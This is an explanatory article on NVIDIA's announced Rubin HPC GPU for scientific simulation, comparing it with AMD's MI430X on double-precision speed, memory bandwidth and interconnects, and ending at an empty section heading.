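# Rubin HPC: why NVIDIA announced a separate GPU for scientific simulation, and how it compares with AMD's MI430X

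## What simulation and AI training each ask of a GPU

NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC, a processor for scientific simulation and data processing, at the SC26 supercomputing conference in Chicago on 16 November 2026 and plans to ship it in 2028 (Deutscher, *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*, 2026). The new chip prioritizes simulation, whereas NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU is mainly for artificial intelligence but also serves science (Lilly, *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*, 2026).

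A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work side by side. Engineers first made GPUs to draw computer graphics. In the mid-2000s scientists began using them for high-performance computing (HPC), which means running large calculations, mostly simulations, on supercomputers. AI researchers followed. By June 2025 all five of the world's fastest supercomputers used GPUs, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). But simulation and AI training differ in the arithmetic they do and in how exact it has to be.

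### The two kinds of program

Take heat spreading along a metal bar. No program can follow the temperature at every point, so it cuts the bar into cells, stores one temperature for each cell, and advances time in short steps. At every step it computes, for every cell:

new T = T + r × (T_left − 2T + T_right)

Here T is the cell's temperature, T_left and T_right are its neighbours' temperatures, and r is a constant that depends on the material, the width of the cells and the length of the step. The formula takes five operations per cell. The program then repeats the calculation with the new temperatures. A model of the weather or the air around a wing does the same in three dimensions, with several quantities in each cell and longer equations. A grid with 1,000 cells along each side has a billion cells, and a run can take millions of steps.

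Programmers call this kind of update, which uses a fixed pattern of neighbours, a stencil. Not every simulation uses stencils. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) profiles eleven applications and benchmarks. Besides heat conduction and gas flow, they include molecular dynamics, which follows individual atoms, and a Monte Carlo code that traces neutrons through a reactor. Much of the work in such programs consists of stencils, sums over long lists, and arithmetic on sparse matrices, which are tables filled mostly with zeros. The paper was written entirely by employees of AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in this market, but its description of the workload is not in dispute.

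Training a neural network is a more uniform job. A network consists of layers, and each layer multiplies a matrix of input values by a matrix of weights, the adjustable numbers in which the network's learning ends up. Training runs examples forward through the layers, measures the error at the end, and works backward with more matrix multiplications to find how each weight should change. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 takes about 137 billion operations on some 50 million numbers, the result included. The chip can therefore use each number thousands of times once it has fetched it. The heat program does its five operations and needs the next cell. (The number of operations per byte moved, called arithmetic intensity, matters a great deal for the choice of chip.)

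Training can also use low-precision numbers. In *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024) write that AI's matrix operations tolerate lower precision without much loss of accuracy, while most simulations in molecular dynamics, mechanics and fluid dynamics depend on double precision. Four of the five authors work for NVIDIA, so NVIDIA and AMD agree on this point. One reason for the difference is that a model's weights are estimates fitted to noisy data, and later training steps can correct earlier rounding errors. A simulation usually can't correct them, because each step takes the previous step's output as the true state.

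### Number formats and rounding error

Computers store fractional numbers as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. In 6.02 × 10²³, the 6.02 gives the digits and the 23 sets the size. A floating-point number likewise has some bits for its digits (the fraction), some for its size (the exponent) and one for its sign. More fraction bits give more digits, and more exponent bits give a wider range.

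| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Decimal digits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 64 | 11 | 52 | about 16 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| FP32 (single precision) | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 7 | about 10³⁸ |
| FP16 (half precision) | 16 | 5 | 10 | about 3 | 65,504 |
| FP8 | 8 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | about 1 | 448 or 57,344 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | less than 1 | 6 |

FP8 comes in two versions because training needs both. Dongarra and colleagues explain that weights and the values passing forward through a network need more digits, while the corrections passing backward need more range. FP4 has only 16 possible bit patterns, so chips extend its range by giving each small block of values a shared scale factor.

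Results that fall between two representable numbers are rounded to one of them, and the small errors can accumulate. If a simulation keeps a clock by adding 0.1 seconds at each step, the clock should read 1,000,000 seconds after ten million steps. In FP32 it reads about 1,088,000, almost 9 per cent too high, because the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers widens as the numbers grow. Once the clock passes 524,288, its possible values are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.1 moves it by 0.125, the nearest multiple. The clock then gains an extra 0.025 seconds at every step, for millions of steps. In FP64 the same loop is off by less than a thousandth of a second.

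Rounding can ruin the result of a single subtraction. Suppose the air pressures in two neighbouring cells are 101,325.014 and 101,325.012 pascals. The difference of 0.002 pascals pushes the air. FP32 numbers near 100,000 are about 0.008 apart, so both pressures round to 101,325.015625. The computed difference is zero, and the air in the model does not move. FP64 keeps about eight correct digits of the difference. The heat formula above has the same weakness because it subtracts neighbouring temperatures that are often almost equal.

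A careful programmer can avoid both failures, for instance by counting the steps as a whole number or by storing only each cell's difference from a standard pressure. FP64 makes most of that care unnecessary. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026), a survey by some forty specialists in numerical computing, compares FP64 to the error-correcting circuits in computer memory: rounding errors still occur, but there is usually enough spare precision that developers don't need to think about them.

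Not every operation in a scientific program needs 64 bits. Dongarra and colleagues describe a solver for a system of 32,000 equations that does most of the computation in FP16, then uses FP64 to refine the answer. On NVIDIA's A100, it ran 4.4 times faster than a pure FP64 solver and was 5.8 times more energy-efficient. To get these gains, programmers have to redesign the algorithm and show that the refinement works for their problem.

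### Cores, memory and links

An NVIDIA GPU has two main kinds of arithmetic unit, CUDA cores and Tensor Cores. A CUDA core is general-purpose. It multiplies two numbers and adds a third on each tick of the chip's clock, and a program can string these operations together in any order. A Tensor Core only multiplies small matrices and adds up the results. The first version, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers with 64 multiply-and-add operations per tick, compared with one for a CUDA core (Del Sozzo et al.). Later versions take larger matrices and formats down to 4 bits.

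The current Rubin GPU has 28,672 CUDA cores (TechSpot, *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores*, 2026) and 896 Tensor Cores (NVIDIA). The heat program would run on the CUDA cores, while a neural network would run mostly on the Tensor Cores.

The number of CUDA cores on a chip is a poor guide to its speed in double precision (FP64), because many of the cores handle only shorter formats. NVIDIA groups its cores into blocks called streaming multiprocessors. In an example from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the GA100 has 32 FP64 cores in each block, while the GA102, a chip of the same generation, has 2.

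The arithmetic units read their data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A very wide path connects the two. The Rubin GPU has eight stacks, each twelve chips high and holding 36 gigabytes, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (2026). Together they hold 288 gigabytes and transfer up to 22 terabytes per second. An FP64 number takes up 8 bytes, so the memory can deliver at most 2.75 trillion of them per second, or 11 trillion 2-byte FP16 numbers. Shorter formats therefore save time in memory transfers as well as in arithmetic.

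Each FP64 quantity in a simulation takes up 8 gigabytes for a billion cells, so a detailed simulation soon outgrows one GPU's memory. The program then splits the grid among many GPUs, and after each step every GPU sends the values along the edges of its section to its neighbours. NVIDIA's NVLink carries this traffic, as well as traffic between GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs). On the Rubin GPU, it carries 3,600 gigabytes per second to other GPUs, about a sixth of the speed of the local memory, and 1,800 gigabytes per second to the CPU. AI training also relies on these links, because large models are spread over many GPUs too.

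### What a FLOPS figure leaves out

Chip makers state speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A teraflops is a trillion of them, a petaflops a thousand trillion and an exaflops a million trillion. Behind each figure stands a number format and a kind of unit. The vector rate is the chip's peak speed on general arithmetic, which on an NVIDIA GPU means the CUDA cores. The matrix rate is its peak speed on matrix multiplication, which usually means the Tensor Cores. Dongarra and colleagues collected these rates, in teraflops, for four generations of NVIDIA GPUs:

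| Rate | V100 (Volta, 2017) | A100 (Ampere, 2020) | H200 (Hopper, 2022) | B200 (Blackwell, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 vector | 7.8 | 9.75 | 33.5 | 40 |
| FP64 matrix | none | 19.5 | 67 | 40 |
| FP16 vector | 31.4 | 78 | 134 | 80 |
| FP16 matrix | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |

The H200's speed can be accurately given as 33.5 or 989 teraflops. The heat program can never exceed the lower figure, because it contains no matrix multiplication for the Tensor Cores to do. In the first three generations in the table, the FP16 matrix rate was about 15 or 16 times the best FP64 rate. On the B200 it is 56 times the best FP64 rate, because NVIDIA more than doubled the FP16 rate and reduced the FP64 matrix rate from 67 to 40 teraflops.

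Formats shorter than FP16 widen the gap further. In June 2026 NVIDIA advertised a single Vera Rubin rack with 7 exaflops for AI and 5 petaflops of native FP64, in a press release that Design & Reuse reprinted as *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers World-Class Supercomputers for Science* (2026). The AI figure is 1,400 times the FP64 figure. The release (NVIDIA, 2026) mentions racks with up to 144 GPUs, and dividing by 144 gives roughly 49 petaflops for AI and 35 teraflops of FP64 per GPU. These are close to the 50 petaflops NVIDIA states for the Rubin GPU in its 4-bit format and the 33 teraflops Świrydowicz and colleagues give for native FP64. The "AI" figure is therefore almost certainly a 4-bit matrix rate.

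The Rubin GPU has another double-precision figure, 200 teraflops. Świrydowicz and colleagues note that it applies only to matrix multiplication and comes from emulation, in which the Tensor Cores combine many low-precision operations into a result of FP64 quality, using a family of methods called the Ozaki scheme. The figure is therefore not comparable with another chip's native vector rate.

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, has a related problem because it uses HPL, a benchmark that solves a large dense system of equations and so mainly measures double-precision matrix multiplication. Dongarra, who helped create HPL, and his colleagues warn that the score may not match the performance of real applications. Agullo and colleagues would like the field to stop quoting bare FLOPS, because a 4-bit operation differs so much from a 64-bit one.

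### Why chip area is scarce

A GPU has limited room for both the FP64 units that simulation needs and the low-precision matrix units that AI needs. The machines that print chips can expose only so much area at once, which caps the size of a single die. The Rubin GPU already joins two dies of the maximum size in one package. Adding more dies would provide more area, but it would also raise the price and the amount of heat to remove.

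FP64 units take up a lot of chip area. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, and a circuit that does this all at once needs hardware for each of those products. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits (52 stored and one implied), so multiplying two of them takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 one-bit products. FP16, with 11 significant bits, needs 121, and FP4, with 2, needs 4. These counts leave out the exponents, adders and wiring, so they are only a rough guide to area, but they explain why a designer can fit many short multipliers in the space of one long one, and why AI buyers, who can use the short ones, prefer them.

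NVIDIA has already traded FP64 speed for FP4 speed once, in the B300 of 2025. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), a paper that argues against FP64 hardware, describes the B300 as the same architecture as the B200 with its Tensor Cores rebalanced for 4-bit numbers. FP64 speed fell from about 40 teraflops on the B200 to 1.2 on the B300. According to figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 runs FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8, whereas halving the number of bits normally doubles the speed.

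*Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026), a study of computers for controlling high-precision optics, found that the B300 was significantly slower than the B200 on the study's main FP64 calculation, even though the B300 has more and faster memory.

NVIDIA brought native FP64 back up to 33 teraflops with the Rubin GPU, still short of the B200's 40. How it will divide the chip area of Rubin HPC is unknown. The company has announced more than 50,000 CUDA cores but no FP64 rate, as Peddie noted in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (2026), and the core count alone doesn't show whether the chip will be strong or weak in double precision.

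## What NVIDIA announced and the reasons it gave

NVIDIA says Rubin HPC will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the only hardware specification for which it has given a number. In a blog post, the company also promises seventh-generation NVLink and "sparse data acceleration", which speeds up access to scattered data. The chip will join the Vera Rubin platform, a family of processors, links and racks that NVIDIA designs to work together. NVIDIA is withholding the chip's FP64 rate, memory, power and price, according to Peddie.

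For the current Rubin GPU, NVIDIA publishes most of these figures:

| | Rubin GPU (2026) | Rubin HPC (2028) |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores | 28,672 | more than 50,000 |
| Tensor Cores | 896 | not stated |
| FP64 rate | 33 teraflops | not stated |
| FP32 rate | 130 teraflops | not stated |
| HBM capacity | 288 gigabytes | not stated |
| HBM bandwidth | 19.2 terabytes per second | not stated |
| NVLink | sixth generation, 3 terabytes per second | seventh generation, speed not stated |

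Press reports disagree about some of the numbers in the Rubin column. For the speed of NVLink 6, Lilly gives 3 terabytes per second, TechSpot 3.6 terabytes and Deutscher 3.6 terabits. Deutscher's terabits should be terabytes, which are eight times larger, but the other two figures both come from NVIDIA. An earlier NVIDIA datasheet gave 3.6 terabytes, and *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that the company lowered it in the weeks before the conference. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported that NVIDIA also cut the memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second but did not change the arithmetic rates.

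Deutscher also gives Rubin 898 Tensor Cores. The right number is 896, four in each of the chip's 224 streaming multiprocessors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*.

### The node

NVIDIA also showed a node, one of the units that make up a supercomputer. It holds two "superchips", each with one Vera CPU and two Rubin HPC GPUs, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026). The node's four GPUs have more than 200,000 CUDA cores in total.

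The Rubin HPC layout resembles that of Vera Rubin NVL4, a node NVIDIA already offers with four current Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs. In June, NVIDIA named Bull, Dell, GIGABYTE, HPE and Supermicro as makers of supercomputing racks that use the NVL4 node. A laboratory might be able to keep much of its rack design for Rubin HPC, though NVIDIA hasn't promised this.

In the current NVL4, NVLink joins only the four GPUs inside the node. When a climate model runs on a thousand nodes, data moving between nodes has to use the ordinary network, which is much slower. In NVIDIA's larger NVL72 rack, each Rubin GPU has 0.45 terabytes per second of network bandwidth, less than a sixth of its NVLink bandwidth. TechSpot notes that earlier NVIDIA roadmaps paired NVLink 7 with much larger groups of GPUs. It is unclear whether Rubin HPC will also come in such groups, which may matter as much as link speed for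 the largest simulations.

All of this could change before 2028. ServerNews points out that NVIDIA changed its plans for Rubin CPX, a GPU for processing long AI prompts, after announcing it. The cuts to Rubin's bandwidth came even later in development, when the chip was about to reach customers.

### What 50,000 cores imply

Rubin has 224 multiprocessors with 128 CUDA cores each, for a total of 28,672 cores. To pass 50,000, NVIDIA needs at least 74 per cent more cores, which means at least 391 multiprocessors if it keeps 128 cores in each.

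Rubin has two dies with 112 working multiprocessors each. Three such dies would give 43,008 cores, fewer than NVIDIA announced, and four would give 57,344. This is presumably why Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, inferred a four-die layout from the core count. TechSpot also thinks the GPU is likely to have several dies, and mentions that NVIDIA once planned a four-die chip, Rubin Ultra, which it has reportedly scaled back.

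NVIDIA has not confirmed any of this. TechSpot says the image NVIDIA released doesn't appear to show a multi-die design, but a promotional picture of a chip two years from sale is weak evidence. NVIDIA's phrase "on a single GPU" could describe either a single-die or a multi-die design, since the company already counts the two-die Rubin as one GPU.

NVIDIA could reach 50,000 cores without four dies in at least two ways. It could put more cores in each multiprocessor, as it did between the A100 and the H100, when the number of single-precision cores per multiprocessor rose from 64 to 128. It could also make room on each die. Rubin's dies are already at the maximum size, so two of them could hold 50,000 cores only with a denser manufacturing process or with less of something else, most obviously Tensor Cores. The core count is therefore compatible with either a Rubin with twice the silicon,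 and correspondingly higher cost and power draw, or a chip of about the same size that gives up AI speed for general arithmetic. Only the second would clearly depart from NVIDIA's recent designs.

### The argument from AI agents

NVIDIA's case for the chip starts with AI agents, meaning programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks on their own. Agents can propose far more candidate materials, molecules and designs than a research team could. Testing them with laboratory experiments and prototypes is slow and expensive, so teams simulate the candidates first and build only the promising ones. More agents therefore mean more simulations. Ian Buck, who runs NVIDIA's data-centre and HPC business, said in a statement that Deutscher and TechSpot both quote: "For agents tackling science and engineering, faster simulation means faster discovery."

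The argument gets stronger as AI models get faster. Suppose an agent takes one hour to design a batch of alloys, and the simulations that test them take nine. A model that designed the batch instantly would shorten the cycle only from ten hours to nine. Simulations that ran three times as fast would shorten it to four. The agent also needs the results before it can choose the next batch, so proposing more alloys in the meantime would only lengthen the queue.

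NVIDIA sells products for both halves of this cycle. At the same conference, NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron for Science, which combines an open AI model, a chemistry dataset and training recipes for building scientific agents. According to Deutscher, the model has 124 billion parameters and uses about a tenth of them at a time, which keeps it fairly cheap to run.

The argument supports more simulation capacity, but it doesn't yet explain why that capacity should come from a separate chip. A laboratory that needs more simulations could also buy more Rubin GPUs, as NVIDIA was recommending five months earlier, in June. At that time, NVIDIA presented Veritas, a Rubin-based system for Los Alamos National Laboratory, as a machine on which agents would advance scientific discovery, and promoted Vera Rubin as a common platform for simulation and AI.

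NVIDIA also has not quantified the extra demand. Some of it may not require a simulation chip, because teams can train a neural network on past simulations, use it to screen most candidates in a fraction of the time, and run the full calculation only for the best. The AI-oriented Rubin would be well suited to this screening.

### Scattered data and the "balanced design"

NVIDIA's second argument is its reason for making a separate chip. According to TechSpot, NVIDIA finds that programs for climate modelling, engineering simulation, genomic analysis and financial risk all fetch a few scattered values from a huge dataset, do a short calculation and repeat this an enormous number of times. The GPU's cores often sit idle while they wait for the data, so adding cores alone would only leave more of them idle.

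Sparse matrices show the problem at its worst. A program stores only the entries that aren't zero, each with the number of its column. Say one row has 2.0 in column 7, 0.5 in column 90,412 and −1.0 in column 3,000,015. To multiply this row by a vector x, the program computes:

2.0 × x[7] + 0.5 × x[90,412] − 1.0 × x[3,000,015]

The three values of x lie far apart in memory. An NVIDIA GPU reads memory in pieces of at least 32 bytes, so it may have to fetch 32 bytes to get one 8-byte number. Each matrix entry then requires 44 bytes of traffic: 8 for the entry, 4 for its column number and 32 for the piece of memory that contains the value of x. The chip does two operations per entry, a multiplication and an addition. At 19.2 terabytes per second, this comes to about 0.9 teraflops, less than 3 per cent of Rubin's FP64 rate. Real programs usually do better because the chip keeps recently used values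 in small, fast memories called caches, but the arithmetic units are still idle most of the time.

NVIDIA hasn't explained how sparse data acceleration works. In the example, if the hardware could fetch only the 8 bytes it needs, the traffic would fall from 44 bytes to 20, and the multiplication would run 2.2 times as fast with the same memory.

The word "sparse" can be confusing here. Deutscher explains it as data with many zeros, such as a telescope image of mostly empty sky. Peddie describes the feature as hardware for reaching scattered data, which is closer to NVIDIA's own description of the workload. The two descriptions are connected because leaving out the zeros scatters the remaining memory accesses. NVIDIA also uses "sparse" for its AI figures. It calls Rubin's 50 petaflops in a 4-bit format a sparse specification, which assumes that the Tensor Cores can skip some of the numbers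 in a matrix, but skipping them doesn't speed up a simulation limited by memory access.

NVIDIA says the new feature speeds up four kinds of routine:

- sparse matrix operations, as above;
- stencils, such as the update of the heated bar;
- sorting, which a particle simulation might use to group particles by location;
- reductions, which combine a long list into one number, such as the total energy of a system.

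These routines all do little arithmetic for each byte they move, but not all of them scatter their memory accesses. Stencils on regular grids and reductions read most of their data in order, so they wouldn't gain much from finer-grained fetching. They need more bandwidth, and NVIDIA hasn't said how much Rubin HPC will have.

That omission makes it hard to assess what NVIDIA calls the chip's "balanced design", in which data movement grows along with compute. Rubin has about 0.67 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each CUDA core. To keep the same bandwidth per core with 50,000 cores, Rubin HPC would need about 33.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and about 5.2 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth instead of 3.

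The number of dies also affects memory bandwidth, because memory stacks sit along the edges of the compute dies. Rubin has four stacks per die. A four-die chip with the same layout would have sixteen stacks and, at today's speed per stack, 38.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which is enough. A two-die chip with eight stacks would need each stack to be about 75 per cent faster.

ServerNews repeats a figure of 3.6 terabytes per second for NVLink 7, which comes from earlier reports, not the announcement. If that figure still holds, the link between GPUs would be only 20 per cent faster, while the number of cores would grow by 74 per cent or more.

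Matching Rubin's ratio may also not be enough. If cores on today's GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data, a chip with the same bandwidth per core will leave them waiting just as long. NVIDIA would have to raise the ratio or make better use of each byte, and sparse data acceleration is presumably meant to do the latter. It is therefore odd to advertise the chip by its core count. NVIDIA probably does so because extra multiprocessors also help fetch data. Each has its own cache and its own circuits for requesting data, so a chip with more of them can keep more requests in progress at once. This helps when the delay comes from waiting for individual values to arrive, but not when a program already uses the memory's full bandwidth.

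### The software released alongside

NVIDIA announced more than half a dozen software tools with the chip, and scientists don't have to wait until 2028 to use them. Several belong to CUDA-X, NVIDIA's collection of libraries, which are sets of ready-made routines that programmers can call instead of writing their own. Deutscher describes four releases:

- cuPhoton.xBeam analyses data from the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of observatories that produces images of black holes.
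- cuPhoton.xLens simulates the plasma in fusion reactors.
- cuSpa, which NVIDIA is making open source, speeds up calculations on the outlines of cells, which biologists use to study how cells are built and how they interact.
- rapids-singlecell, an existing tool for analysing cells, now comes in a container, a package that includes everything the program needs to run.

ServerNews reports that NVIDIA also expects agents to call the libraries' routines themselves, so an agent with an idea to test can start an optimized simulation without a programmer having to write one.

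NVIDIA's most striking claim is that xBeam does in eight minutes some analyses that used to take a month, a speedup of about 5,400 times. The task is demanding because the ring around the black hole M87* spans just 42 microarcseconds on the sky, about the size of an orange on the Moon seen from Earth (NVIDIA, 2026). But a newer chip alone can't explain a speedup this large. It must come at least partly from a change of method, a move from CPUs to GPUs, more processors, or some mix of these, and the comparison as Deutscher reports it doesn't separate them. Some researchers could therefore gain far more from rewriting their software than from Rubin HPC.

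### "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell"

NVIDIA made one performance claim for the chip itself. In a post from its AI infrastructure account on the social network X, which Lilly reproduces, the company promised "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell", the generation before Rubin. The post doesn't name a benchmark, number format or particular Blackwell chip. The press accounts don't explain what was measured either, and ServerNews, which describes the blog post in some detail, doesn't mention the claim.

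The figure is ambiguous without a definition, because Blackwell includes both the B200, with 40 teraflops of FP64, and the B300, with 1.2. Tripling the B200's throughput would give 120 teraflops, while tripling the B300's would give 3.6, about a ninth of what Rubin already has.

The advertised factor of three may come from a comparison of peak FP32 rates. The B200 reaches about 80 teraflops in FP32 and Rubin reaches 130. With 74 per cent more cores than Rubin at the same speed per core, Rubin HPC would reach about 227 teraflops, or 2.8 times the B200. A few more cores or a slightly faster clock would bring the ratio to three. This is a guess, and peak rates would be an awkward basis for the claim because NVIDIA promotes the chip on data movement, which they don't measure.

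NVIDIA may instead have averaged its predictions for a set of real simulation programs. That would be a more useful measure, but comparing the new chip with Blackwell rather than Rubin makes its improvement look larger. The B200's memory has a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second, and Rubin's has 2.4 times as much. A program limited entirely by memory bandwidth should therefore run about 2.4 times as fast on Rubin as on the B200. If Rubin HPC ran that program three times as fast as the B200, it would be only 25 per cent faster than Rubin, which NVIDIA sells today, and would arrive two years later.

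NVIDIA advertises its current Vera Rubin NVL4 node as up to four times as fast as Grace Hopper in scientific simulation. This claim doesn't help with the comparison, because Grace Hopper belongs to the generation before Blackwell and "up to" normally refers to the most favourable program.

### Precision is not part of the pitch

NVIDIA gave agents, scattered data and balance as its reasons for Rubin HPC. It did not present the GPU as an answer to complaints about double precision (FP64). TechSpot considers the missing FP64 details important because AMD was promoting much stronger FP64 performance at the same conference.

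ServerNews goes further and says the announcement is formally a return to traditional HPC, after years in which NVIDIA made little progress on FP64 and relied on emulation. This is the outlet's interpretation, though a reasonable one given the company's history. A simulation chip would make commercial sense with either more FP64 units or Rubin's current mix of units and better data flow. If Rubin HPC had the same FP64 speed per CUDA core as Rubin, 50,000 cores would give about 58 teraflops, more than the B200's 40 but less than the 67 the H200 reaches on matrix multiplication.

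NVIDIA's silence is more noticeable because it advertises FP64 elsewhere. In June, it gave a native FP64 figure for the whole rack when promoting Vera Rubin to laboratories. On 13 November, three days before announcing Rubin HPC, it published a post on new FP64 algorithms in cuBLAS, its library for matrix arithmetic. It opens the post by observing that many simulations, from molecular chemistry to materials science, spend most of their running time on high-precision calculations with dense matrices (those with few zeros).

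NVIDIA's examples of what agents will propose fit poorly with its case for Rubin HPC. They are mainly materials and molecules, while its examples of programs that wait for scattered data come from climate, engineering, genomics and finance. NVIDIA says in the cuBLAS post that dense, high-precision arithmetic limits many simulations of materials and molecules. Sparse data acceleration would do little for those programs, and the FP64 matrix rate is their most important specification.

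## AMD's case for native double precision

AMD has made precision the main selling point of the MI430X, its chip for scientists, while NVIDIA left precision out of its pitch for Rubin HPC. When AMD (2026) previewed the MI430X in May, it called FP64 foundational for scientific discovery. AMD wants FP64 to run on dedicated circuits and considers emulation suitable for only some supercomputer workloads.

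### Why AMD wants FP64 circuits

In a June post, AMD names climate models, advanced materials, aircraft design and nuclear fusion as areas that still rely on FP64. Another is national security, which AMD mentions as a use of El Capitan, a supercomputer with AMD chips at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Experiments in these areas are slow and expensive, so a laboratory often has little data to check a simulation against, and a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

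AMD also argues that AI will need accurate simulations. In its May preview, AMD says it expects many scientific AI models to learn from simulated data, and warns that they will inherit any errors in that data. This is a real danger when the errors are systematic, as when simulated air stands still because FP32 rounded away a pressure difference. Small random errors matter less, because a network tends to average them out along with other noise in its training data. AMD gives no example of a model that failed because its training simulations lacked precision.

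The technical objections to emulation come from Nicholas Malaya, an AMD engineer and co-author of the company's paper on the limits of Ozaki emulation. According to TechBriefly (2026), Malaya said in January that emulation starts to break down in materials science, combustion and banded linear algebra (matrices whose nonzero entries all lie near the diagonal), because these problems are much less well conditioned. In a badly conditioned problem, a tiny change in the input changes the answer a lot. Take these two equations:

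x + y = 2

x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1 and y = 1. Changing the last number to 2.0002, a difference of 0.005 per cent, moves the solution to x = 0 and y = 2. An emulated multiplication that is slightly less exact than FP64 could cause similarly large errors in a much larger system. Extra operations can make the emulation more accurate, but Malaya said they can also eliminate its speed advantage.

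Malaya also objected that NVIDIA's emulation doesn't fully follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard includes infinity, separate positive and negative zeros, and NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation such as 0 ÷ 0. These special values help programmers catch mistakes. If one cell of a weather model produces a NaN, it spreads to the values computed from it, which shows the programmer that the run has failed. If the emulation turned the NaN into an ordinary number, the simulation would continue with a false value.

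AMD's executives expect the need for high precision to last. In June, Joseph George, who heads AMD's AI and supercomputing business, responded to a debate about whether FP8 arithmetic and the Ozaki scheme could together replace FP64. TechNews' *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (2026) reports that George ruled out giving up FP64 in the short term, because science and several key industries can't compromise on accuracy. That is a modest commitment for laboratories, which keep their programs through several generations of machines. An AMD executive went further in November, saying that high-precision workloads will "exist for a very long time" even as AI spreads (Roach, *Researchers ‘recognize that AI will never replace HPC,’ says AMD executive*, 2026).

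### What the MI430X offers

These statements are forecasts. AMD's product plans are better evidence of its beliefs, because it has designed a chip around FP64. The table compares the MI430X with the MI355X, AMD's previous flagship, and the MI455X, which AMD launched for large-scale AI in July 2026.

| | MI355X | MI455X | MI430X |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 vector rate | 78.6 teraflops | 5 teraflops | 288 teraflops |
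| FP64 matrix rate | 78.6 teraflops | 5 teraflops | not stated |
| FP4 rate | about 10 petaflops | 40.3 petaflops | 9.2 petaflops |
| HBM capacity | 288 gigabytes | 432 gigabytes | 432 gigabytes |
| HBM bandwidth | 8 terabytes per second | 23.3 terabytes per second | 23.3 terabytes per second |

The headline figure of 288 teraflops is a vector rate, although AMD's product page specifies "FP64 (Vector)" in the footnotes and not next to the number. The heat program from earlier could therefore use the circuits that deliver this rate, but memory speed may keep it far below the peak. AMD also claims 8.7 times the FP64 rate of NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU, which is a like-for-like comparison because Rubin's 33 teraflops is also a native vector rate.

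AMD hasn't published the MI430X's double-precision matrix rate. It can hardly be lower than the vector rate of 288 teraflops, since a program can also multiply matrices on the vector units. It may well be the same, as the matrix and vector rates are equal on both the MI355X and the MI455X. *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026) puts AMD's projected score on HPL, the TOP500 benchmark, at about 66 per cent of the stated peak, or 190 teraflops. HPL scores always fall short of the peak, so this would fit a matrix rate of 288 teraflops or higher.

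All of the MI430X's speeds are engineering projections, and AMD has raised them as the design progressed. When AMD first described the chip in November 2025, it projected memory bandwidth of 19.6 terabytes per second. In May 2026 it projected "more than 200" teraflops of FP64, and by July it was projecting 288 teraflops and 23.3 terabytes per second. On its product page, AMD advertises a 6 per cent bandwidth lead over Rubin, based on NVIDIA's earlier figure of 22 terabytes per second. NVIDIA now gives 19.2 terabytes per second, which increases AMD's lead to 21 per cent.

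The MI430X's larger memory, 432 gigabytes, also helps with simulations. On a grid of a billion cells, it can hold 54 FP64 values per cell, compared with 36 on Rubin. A laboratory can give each GPU a larger section of the grid, which reduces the share of the data that has to travel between GPUs.

AMD plans to put four MI430X GPUs in a node with one of its EPYC processors. Each GPU links directly to the other three and can send up to 384 gigabytes per second in total, or 128 to each if divided evenly. This is slow compared with the memory, but when a simulation is split across the GPUs, they only have to exchange the data at the edges of their sections. Suppose each GPU holds a cube of a billion cells. One face has a million cells, or 8 megabytes per quantity, and takes about 63 microseconds to send. Reading and writing the whole cube once takes about 690 microseconds even at full memory speed,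 so the GPU could exchange its edges while it computes the interior. However, programs that send many tiny messages depend more on the delay of each message than on bandwidth.

Peddie also reports that AMD projects speedups of 3.96 to 5.57 times over its older MI300A on four benchmarks covering dense arithmetic, mixed precision, memory bandwidth and communication. AMD measured the MI300A but estimated the MI430X from models and preliminary silicon targets, so laboratories can't yet treat the speedups as measured results. The memory projection, on the BabelStream benchmark, comes to about 86 per cent of the stated bandwidth, or 20 terabytes per second.

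AMD gives only "2027" as the release date and says on its MI400 series page that more details will follow. Peddie narrows this to the first half of the year in *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly*.

### AMD's split between AI and science

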